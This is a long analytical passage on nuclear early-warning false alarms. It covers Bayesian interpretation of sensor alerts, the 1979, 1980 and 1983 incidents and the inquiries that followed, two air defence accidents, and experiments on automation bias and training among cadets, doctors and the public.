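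Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modeled false alarms by assuming that the United States and Russia require satellites and radars to agree in calm periods but accept one kind of sensor in a crisis. They call the first policy launch under attack and the second launch on warning, and say that analysts disagree about whether and when either country has followed them. Marsh (1985), in the thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, concluded that accidental war was not very probable under launch under attack but significantly more likely under launch on warning. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD false-alarm data to estimate the risk if the superpowers adopted launch on warning. They found about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy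 crisis. Their estimate applies to the equipment of the time, and a leader might still decide not to launch after such an alarm.

Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair on how the rule worked at NORAD. The command in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two justified high confidence that an attack was under way. Once intelligence pointed to war, a false alarm from a single sensor could be enough for high confidence. NORAD also worried about sabotage, so in a nuclear crisis it could treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

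Intelligence can justify raising the prior, but Blair's rule gave it too much weight. In the example, a second independent sensor multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900. To have the same effect, intelligence would have to raise the chance of an attack that day from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 100, and a general sense of tension hardly justifies that.

### Nobody knows the true prior

There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so nobody can calculate the base rate from past attacks. An abstract from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, treats the probability as a degree of belief and warns that the figures may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence. *What Are the Odds* (2018) applied Bayes' rule to three routes to nuclear war and arrived at a combined probability it called quite high, but it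 relied on assumed priors. Barrett and colleagues had no historical case from which to estimate the probability that leaders would launch in response to a convincing false alarm in a crisis, so they treated every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely.

Nobody knows the daily chance of an attack, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with different values. If the chance is ten times higher than in the example, a report from one sensor is about 9 per cent likely to be real, and if it is ten times lower, about 0.1 per cent. When two independent sensors agree, the corresponding figures are 99.9 per cent and 91 per cent. The answer therefore depends much less on the assumed chance of an attack when the sensors are independent.

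Sensible people can also disagree about the same alarm because they start from different priors. An official who thinks the chance of an attack today is 1 in 1,000 should read the single-sensor alarm as 91 per cent likely to be real, while a colleague who thinks it is 1 in 1,000,000 should read it as 1 per cent. Both calculations are correct, so the two should discuss the reasons for their initial estimates and whether those reasons are independent of the alarm. If software has already flagged preparations for an attack, and the same software then helps to classify the launch signal, the official may count one piece of evidence twice.

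The details of a warning are also evidence. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged the 1983 alarm to be false, later explained that nobody starts a war "with only five missiles", as Sankaran (2019) recounts in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*. In terms of Bayes' rule, Petrov thought a report of five missiles was much less likely in a real attack than a report of hundreds. His argument depended on an assumption about American plans, and it would be weaker if the suspected attacker had few missiles or planned a limited strike.

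Missing evidence can also be informative. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modelled the weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, but analysts misread it at the time. Sankaran proposes an algorithm that would look for reasons to think an alarm is false, but it would add little unless it had evidence that the original warning had not used.

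### Where to set the alarm

A detector needs a threshold, the signal strength at which it raises an alarm. Suppose engineers raise the threshold in the example, so that the detector catches only 90 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on only 1 day in 1,000,000. A report would then be about 47 per cent likely to be real, up from 1 per cent, but the detector would miss ten times as many attacks. The 2011 manual describes this trade-off as "adjustable" and states that false reports can never be eliminated.

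The right setting depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If *p* is the probability of an attack, *M* the harm from failing to act on a real one and *F* the harm from acting on a false alarm, acting is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*. Calling a meeting over a false alarm does little harm, so even a small chance of attack justifies a meeting. Launching missiles by mistake would start a nuclear war. If that would be 99 times as bad as failing to launch in time, the chance of attack would have to exceed 99 per cent, which is slightly higher than the chance when two independent sensors report an attack in the calm example.

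*M* depends on a country's forces as well as on the attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) argued for forces that could survive an attack and so would not have to fire as soon as "the lights start flashing". If a country can still retaliate after an attack, it loses less by waiting and can demand stronger evidence before firing.

Militaries already set different thresholds for different purposes. According to Hayes, US commanders accept more false reports in regional missile warning because troops may have very little time to take cover, while strategic warning is supposed to be unambiguous. The strategic system also checks warnings in stages. Barrett and colleagues report that between 1977 and 1983 the United States held 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year, the first calls to check a possible attack. The next stage, a threat assessment conference,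 took place either twice a year or not at all. Barrett and colleagues knew of no missile attack conference, the stage that brings in the president.

Countries may also weigh the two mistakes differently. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI. Unlike US military analysts, the Chinese writers worried mainly about missed attacks. A state with a smaller nuclear force has some reason to worry about them, since a surprise attack could destroy more of its ability to retaliate.

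### Doing the arithmetic beforehand

A president with ten minutes to decide will not work through Bayes' rule, and it would be unwise to rely on anyone else to do so during the conference calls. The arithmetic therefore has to be done in peacetime and built into procedures and displays. The US system already works partly this way. Saltini and colleagues describe how its software classifies and escalates the first alerts using preset thresholds.

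Blum and Paté-Cornell model an analyst who updates the probability of an attack as each signal arrives and then either issues one of several alerts or waits for more information. Each alert corresponds to a response that planners have already prepared, and the model accounts for the harm a false alert would do and the time the response needs. They expect that analysts would need software to use the model. They also assume that the analyst and the leader agree on how bad each outcome would be, and a government would have to establish that agreement before a crisis.

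A display based on this work could show what the infrared sensors and the radars have each reported, and whether the two reports passed through the same software. It could give the chance of an attack for a low, a middle and a high prior, instead of a single confidence score. A leader would see whether the conclusion depended on already expecting a war.

The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Sankaran quotes, cautioned that the warning system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". A display that showed only one number would make this worse, because somebody would have chosen the prior behind the number years earlier. The leader should know who chose that prior and be able to change it.

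## What do past false alarms and misread warnings show?

The best documented false missile warnings happened at NORAD in 1979 and 1980, when computers displayed Soviet missiles that no sensor had detected. A Soviet alarm in 1983 is more famous, though the evidence about it is thinner. People recognised all of these alarms as false before anyone launched a missile. In two conventional air defence accidents, in 1988 and 2003, crews misjudged their computers' output and shot down the wrong aircraft.

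### November 1979: test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. NORAD launched ten fighters. The president's airborne command post took off without the president, and missile crews went on their highest alert, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Six minutes into the alarm, satellite data had not confirmed an attack.

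During one false alarm, engineers were testing NORAD's new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, gives this account and corrects the usual story that somebody loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. In March 1980 he was still unsure whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

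Sources disagree about the date of another well-known false alarm. Robert Gates, a White House official at the time, wrote that a 3 a.m. call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with news of 250 Soviet missiles, and that a second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and put 200 and then 2,020 missiles on Strategic Air Command's screens, whereas the November screens showed 1,400, according to a later National Security Archive collection. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which suggests he merged the two alarms.

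Senator Gary Hart, a member of the Armed Services Committee, went to NORAD after the November alarm and asked why engineers were testing software on the live warning computer. The briefers told him that NORAD had already asked for a separate one and had failed to get it for "lack of funds". After the alarm the military found $16 million for a separate test centre, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.)

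The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, took the complaint more seriously. He wrote in a memo that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### June 1980: a failed chip

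NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending test messages. These had the same format as a real attack report, but with zeros for the number of missiles. In the spring of 1980, a circuit in the communications equipment apparently began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

On 28 May SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and a reserve command post in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, though NORAD began to investigate. The fault lasted much longer on 3 June. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructed that night from declassified documents, which give conflicting times for some events.

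| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
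| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD issues a formal "no" |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports, based on interviews, that officers at all the command posts disbelieved the numbers within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. SAC could at least partly check the sensors itself because satellites and coastal radars sent it data on submarine-launched missiles directly. It depended more heavily on NORAD for intercontinental missiles.

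Even so, the alert lasted for more than half an hour. Hart and Goldwater accepted that the Pentagon's duty officer called the second, more senior conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers this far too generous and sees no good reason for either conference once NORAD had reported that its sensors were clear. He thinks the officers followed their checklists, which did not cover a display that nobody trusted. The Pacific aircraft took off after NORAD had judged the warning false, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

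NORAD then ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, but left the other command posts connected. On 6 June the false missile warnings came back. SAC's crews started their engines again, although NORAD had been trying to reproduce the error, and SAC kept the alert going for 17 minutes.

Investigators traced the alarms to a 46-cent chip. The Pentagon expressed "high confidence" in this explanation in a statement reprinted in the record of the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems* (1981), and a team of outside computer experts agreed. But the secretary of defense told Carter in July that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests. Podvig adds that stray 2s would not explain the 9,000 missiles of 28 May, or the 6 missiles displayed at the Pentagon on 6 June. The chip is the most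 likely cause, but the evidence is incomplete.

To prevent further false alarms, NORAD changed its test messages so that they no longer resembled attack reports, added software to check that each message went out as written, and installed a screen showing what it was sending. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Under new instructions, the officer was first to compare NORAD's report with data coming directly from the sensors under most conditions.

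### What the outside inquiries found

In June 1980 the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Hart and Senator Barry Goldwater to investigate. Hart visited NORAD and the Pentagon's command centre, while committee staff went to SAC and questioned defence officials. Less than four months later the senators produced a classified report and a public one.

From January 1979 to June 1980, there were 3,703 routine missile display conferences, all prompted by sensor detections or changes in how the sensors were set up. Another 147 conferences dealt with possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference. The causes were a simulation in November 1979, a faulty computer chip in June 1980, a decaying rocket body that a radar mistook for a launch, and a Soviet training exercise with real missiles.

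These figures left out messages corrupted by the computers and communications equipment. NORAD estimated that this happened two or three times a year, but it kept no record of it before June 1980. NORAD also could not see what it was sending to the other command posts, so on 3 June its officers correctly said that the sensors were clear while their own equipment was sending out warnings of an attack. These were the inquiry's most useful findings, because no conference log would have revealed either problem.

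The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war and that "the human part correctly evaluated" the false information, but they asked whether the crews could have recognised a real attack that began with a burst of false data. They also criticised the division of the warning system among four Air Force commands and recommended putting its resources under one commander. They thought the people who judge whether an attack is under way should remain separate from those who respond to it. Their last major recommendation was to exempt warning computers from normal government purchasing rules, which they blamed for long delays.

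GAO began its inquiry in December 1980 at the request of Representative Jack Brooks, who was disturbed by the suggestion that the purchasing rules were at fault. Brooks had an interest in the answer because the rules came from the Brooks Act. Because they had little time, the auditors worked mainly at NORAD's headquarters. They could also draw on official documents, NORAD's written answers to their questions, and three reviews of the system that they had carried out since 1978.

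GAO found no evidence that the purchasing rules had caused the alarms, and a senior Pentagon official agreed at the House hearing. The auditors blamed the 1979 failure on faulty procedures and the 1980 failure on too few checks on outgoing messages, and considered both preventable. They traced the system's wider troubles to divided management and an order to use standard military computers that did not suit the work. Eight contractors had reported to four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. NORAD had postponed 49 missile warning requirements because the computers had too little capacity. GAO recommended no longer requiring NORAD to use the standard computers, but saw no need yet for the exemption the senators wanted.

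Operators had known about some of the worst problems. NORAD had protested against the standard computers and asked for a separate test machine, and its superiors overruled it both times. The inquiries added a public account of the problems and recommendations that Congress could pursue.

The inquiries missed things too. The senators' public report does not mention the warning of 28 May, which was not widely known until the National Security Archive published the documents in 2012. Neither inquiry examined why the alert of 3 June lasted so long. GAO also listed a threat assessment conference on 6 June, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, confirms that it never took place.

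### What became of the recommendations

The military made the narrow repairs quickly. Officials approved the purchase of the test centre in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, and it began work in September 1980. In January 1981 the Air Force set up an office responsible for the technical integrity of the whole warning system.

Larger changes took years. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. attack warning system 'obsolete'* reported that in March 1982 a House committee still described the system as dangerously obsolete. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985), a progress report to Congress by the head of GAO, found that NORAD was still using the standard computers. The Joint Chiefs had released NORAD from having to use them in August 1981. The Pentagon had promised replacements by 1987 but now expected them in 1992 at the earliest. A backup power supply, which GAO had urged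 for years, was almost finished.

Bowsher also reported that false events "have not stopped", and that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts processed data differently, so the same sensor data could produce different assessments. The Air Force had known about the differences since 1980 and had resolved about half of them. A House committee had asked for quarterly progress reports, which the Pentagon called "a little much for us to do". GAO found no sign that Congress had received any. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that, after almost eight years of work, no phase of five modernisation programmes was in operation.

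Outside inquiries were much better at getting a known fault repaired than a system replaced. Both inquiries began only after an alarm, unlike the later fail-safe reviews, which looked for weaknesses across nuclear systems.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then reported four more. The computer rated the first report as highly reliable.

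Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out a probable cause from the positions of the satellite and the sun. Soviet engineers had set the satellites to view the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds could reflect sunlight toward the satellite. If this is right, the satellite correctly measured a bright infrared source, but software that followed written rules misclassified it as missiles in conditions its designers had not foreseen.

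Petrov could not see the clouds, but he doubted that an attack would begin with so few missiles, and he had no confirmation from radar. He reported a false alarm to his commanders, although he was not certain. He later said investigators had tried to make him the scapegoat for equipment the military had rushed into service. The year after the false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

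Podvig, interviewed in Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025), thinks Petrov's admirers go too far in calling him the man who saved the world. The alarm went automatically to higher command centres, and Petrov could neither order a launch nor prevent one. Podvig says the leadership would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. He is an expert on these forces, but the article he co-wrote in 2000 called the launch arrangements of the time unclear, and the Soviet record has nothing like the American documents on the 1979 and 1980 false alarms. Petrov's report still mattered, because his superiors would otherwise have had only the computer's assessment from the satellite centre.

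### Two air defence accidents

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iran Air airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and the captain took it for an Iranian fighter. The system's display made it easier to mistake the climb for a descent, because it gave the altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the case to argue that such accidents can begin years earlier, when software contractors lose touch with the crews who will use their product.

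Patriot crews made the opposite mistake in 2003. During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 as enemy missiles. The crews accepted the classifications and shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen.

Enemy missiles were far rarer than friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory panel's count of nine missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter in the first 30 days, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. If Patriot radars had detected every sortie and misclassified only one in 10,000 as a missile, they would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. The battery that hit the Tornado was also still waiting for its communications equipment, so the crew had fewer ways to check the system's classification.

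Telling crews to trust computers less might have saved the Tornado, but the *Vincennes* crew needed to pay more attention to the computer's data. Crews have to know when a particular system is likely to be wrong and what they can check it against. Hawley (2017) drew on more than 35 years as an Army psychologist working with air defence systems to write *Patriot Wars*, which treats the Patriot accidents as a problem of automation and training as well as equipment.

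*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. CSET found that organisations can use the same technology very differently, depending on their doctrine, their operating procedures and how they train and certify crews, and that any of these can encourage the bias. A service that wants its crews to question the software therefore has to give them the authority and practice to do so. CSET also found that such efforts can succeed without preventing every accident. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of training, because the two systems do different jobs in different places, but psychologists have tested that effect in experiments.

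### A short and selective record

Historians can study these alarms because none of them led to a nuclear war. Officers who judged correctly only four times in five would still have had a 41 per cent chance of getting all four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 right, so their success is weak evidence that people will always catch a false warning. The circumstances also helped. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if relations with Moscow had been worse or if Soviet missile tests had coincided with the false data.

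Deep learning could make a false warning harder to recognise. In June 1980, the missile counts on the warning displays changed erratically, differed between command posts and did not match the sensor data. Data-fusion software could give every command post the same plausible mistake. Officers in 1980 could also telephone NORAD, where people knew what the sensors had detected. Podvig warns that such a call may not establish whether a warning is real if NORAD itself does not know how an algorithm produced it.

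## Do people trust machine warnings too much, and does training help?

In experiments, people both follow wrong advice from machines (automation bias) and reject advice they would be wiser to follow (algorithm aversion). A remedy for one mistake can make the other worse.

Automation bias can lead an officer to report an attack only because the software does (an error of commission) or to overlook a missile because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). Experiments have mostly tested errors of commission, so they are a poor guide to how crews would behave with a filter that removes false missile tracks.

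In a typical experiment, a participant answers a question, sees advice from a machine and may then change the answer. Researchers deliberately make some of the advice wrong. Counting how often people change their answers does not show whether they trust the machine too much, because changing is right when the advice is right. In their review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) excluded studies that measured only how often people changed their answers. They also concluded that people's stated trust in a system does not show whether they rely on it appropriately. A survey in which officers called themselves sceptical of AI would therefore be weak evidence of how they would respond to an alarm.

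### Who relies on AI most?

The largest experiment in a military setting suggests that people with moderate knowledge of AI are the most willing to follow it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by a few visible features. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten harder rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

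In most rounds, participants then received advice that they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants could keep or change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI with a short quiz and questions about what they had heard about AI, whether they had used it and whether they could program. With other factors held constant, people with the lowest score had a 20 per cent chance of changing an answer after advice from the AI, compared with 25 per cent for those with a middling score and 16 per cent for those with the highest.

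One proposed explanation is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it. Beginners see its promise but not its limits, and people who know a lot have learned when to check it.

If this is right, a one-hour briefing on AI could make a minister more inclined to defer to it. But the curve is weak evidence for that, because it shows only how often people changed their answers, and some of the extra changes in the middle were improvements. The results for participants who had done badly during practice support the explanation better. Among them, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

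The expert end of the curve also includes few people. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and about three-quarters scored below roughly 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, without teaching anyone, so they could not observe whether a course moves a person along the curve.

Relying on advice can also be sensible when someone cannot tell the aircraft apart and the adviser has supposedly passed extensive tests. The average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than tossing a coin. People who got all five right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. A warning officer who can read the sensor data should likewise be harder to sway than one who cannot.

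Whether participants preferred advice from a person or a machine depended on how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers most often for the human analyst when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still being tested.

### Are future officers different?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

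| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed an answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was "well tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was "still being tested" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The last two rows are shares of all the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The paper's summary statistics also give higher overall rates of changing an answer, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but cadets changed their answers much less often on either measure.

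The cadets took into account how well tested the adviser was said to be, while the public barely did. That habit is useful in an officer if the information about testing is honest. The experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets were responding to a sentence about testing, and a supplier's exaggerated claim might have influenced them in the same way.

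More troublingly, cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice that contradicted them. The paper's counts imply that the two groups together rejected at least three-quarters of such advice. Distrust of machines may not be the reason, since cadets were about as reluctant to change their answers for a human analyst (6.1 per cent) as for the AI (6.5 per cent). Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate dislike of an algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer. Either way, an officer in a warning centre who had already decided that an alarm was false might dismiss good evidence that it was real.

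The study cannot show that West Point's training made cadets better at resisting wrong advice. West Point selects its students, so the training was not randomly assigned. Before receiving any advice, the cadets correctly identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools had become more familiar. They all attended one American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

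The cadets still differed after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The adjustment could not account for unmeasured differences, such as motivation. A person's background in AI did not significantly predict whether they would follow wrong advice, which counts against the case for AI literacy. The cadets differed in some way that the AI knowledge score did not capture.

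The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence. Horowitz was more careful, telling the outlet that the study "suggests" such training could be effective and that the cadets' preparation was probably not typical of the US military. A stronger test would give the course to a randomly chosen half of a group of officers and compare the two halves.

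### A false alarm in a simulated nuclear crisis

Identifying aircraft is very different from deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, but an undergraduate thesis tested a task closer to that decision. *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment in which 113 people faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

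Some participants also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI model trained on military data, but Tao had controlled its content. The assessment was supposedly based on the same 25 indicators, so participants had no reason to think that the AI had secret evidence.

After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among people whose AI had been reliable in all four earlier crises, 31.4 per cent launched a strike. The rate was 9.1 per cent among those whose AI had once given an absurdly high estimate for a quiet situation, and 8.8 per cent among those who had no AI.

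These percentages correspond to 11 of 35 people, 4 of 44 and 3 of 34. The main result therefore depends on about eight more launches than expected without the AI. Tao found the difference statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the true launch rate in the group of 35 could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 48 per cent. The participants were also unlike the people who handle real warnings. About 68 per cent reported no relevant expertise, and 9 per cent had a military affiliation.

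Tao did not test the effect of the same assessment coming from a person, and acknowledges that a credible human adviser might have been just as persuasive. The aircraft experiment makes this quite likely, since its participants followed a well-tested human at least as readily as a well-tested algorithm. The thesis shows that a trusted source can lead people to override the evidence in front of them, but not that machines are especially persuasive.

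The launch decisions also reflect how much risk people were willing to accept. Participants tended to launch once they thought an attack was about 61 per cent likely, so the AI's figure of 67 per cent was just high enough to persuade someone who believed it to launch. Anyone who launched on that figure was accepting a one-in-three chance of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. Teaching people to doubt the software would not correct their judgment of when a launch is justified.

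Tao suggests that automation bias could be weaker in a real crisis, because people may think harder when lives are at stake and senior officials may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But it could also be stronger, because officials would be under more stress and the software might analyse thousands of indicators that nobody had time to read. Operators might also have seen the software work well for years, whereas Tao's participants had seen only four results.

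People's existing beliefs may affect which machine warnings they accept. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop of the European Leadership Network, a think tank, in which groups worked through a simulated nuclear crisis. Participants embraced the AI when it supported their views and dismissed it when it did not. Confident speakers often influenced a group's decision more than the data did. The workshop drew on discussion and self-reflection, so it cannot measure how common this is. If leaders do behave this way, they would be more likely to believe a false alarm and dismiss a correct "all clear" when they already expected an attack.

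### Does it help to see the machine fail?

Tao interprets the low launch rate after an earlier failure as evidence that practice with failures can protect people against automation bias. Such practice would be easy to provide, since one bad forecast in an exercise was enough. Tao's interpretation also fits a review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite. The review found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, so a tool that has never failed may be the hardest to supervise.

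But the participants may have learned to ignore the AI. In Tao's final crisis the AI was wrong, so anyone who disregarded it made the right decision. A fairer test would include another crisis in which the AI correctly detected a danger that was hard to see in the indicators. If people who had seen the AI fail also dismissed that warning, the exercise would have replaced automation bias with algorithm aversion.

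There is some reason to expect this. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a system more after it failed, even if it was normally highly reliable. Raees and Papangelis also list a poor first impression among the things that made people worse at telling good AI advice from bad. An exercise would need to include correct warnings as well as failures, and give people some way to tell them apart.

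Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, either. Tao's participants made their final decision minutes after seeing the AI fail, whereas a warning officer might go back to a shift in which the software is right hundreds of times in a row.

### Do expertise and AI courses protect doctors?

Some of the best evidence on professionals comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with the right one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

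When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience helped substantially, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found that the more senior trainees were much less susceptible, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the sample was so small.

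An experienced radiologist has seen many cancers and can recognise when a machine's suggestion looks wrong. Warning crews can gain similar experience with missile launches and faulty sensors, but nobody has experience of recognising a nuclear attack. Expertise should therefore protect against machine errors more when an operator judges a track than when a commander judges whether the tracks amount to an attack.

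*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had studied AI as well as medicine. Their 20-hour AI course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

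Doctors who received AI recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for doctors whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That gap averages all six cases, so if the errors did not harm the doctors' work on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, but about 70 per cent of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

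Both groups of doctors had taken the 20-hour course, so the training did not eliminate over-reliance. The trial cannot show whether it reduced over-reliance, because there was no untrained group for comparison. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from AI support when they also receive AI-literacy training. A course could therefore help people make better use of good advice while leaving them vulnerable to bad advice.

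Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue for teaching people how AI works, because those who do not understand a system have no principled basis for deciding when to rely on it. This is plausible, but they propose a teaching method and do not test whether it changes anyone's decisions. General knowledge is also limited, since a doctor may know that language models make mistakes without being able to tell that a particular recommendation is one. A president would have the same difficulty, probably after much less than 20 hours of instruction.

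### Can a better display reduce over-reliance?

Of the three remedies, changing how the machine presents its advice has the best experimental support, although many popular designs do not work. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on whether people could distinguish good AI advice from bad. Getting a second opinion helped, and so did cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept the machine's answer. Explanations that showed similar examples or highlighted influential features had no effect, and neither did displaying the AI's uncertainty.

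Each of these findings rests on at most three studies, and 20 of the 22 experiments used novices. The findings are therefore more a reason to test a design on warning crews before buying it than to assume it will work.

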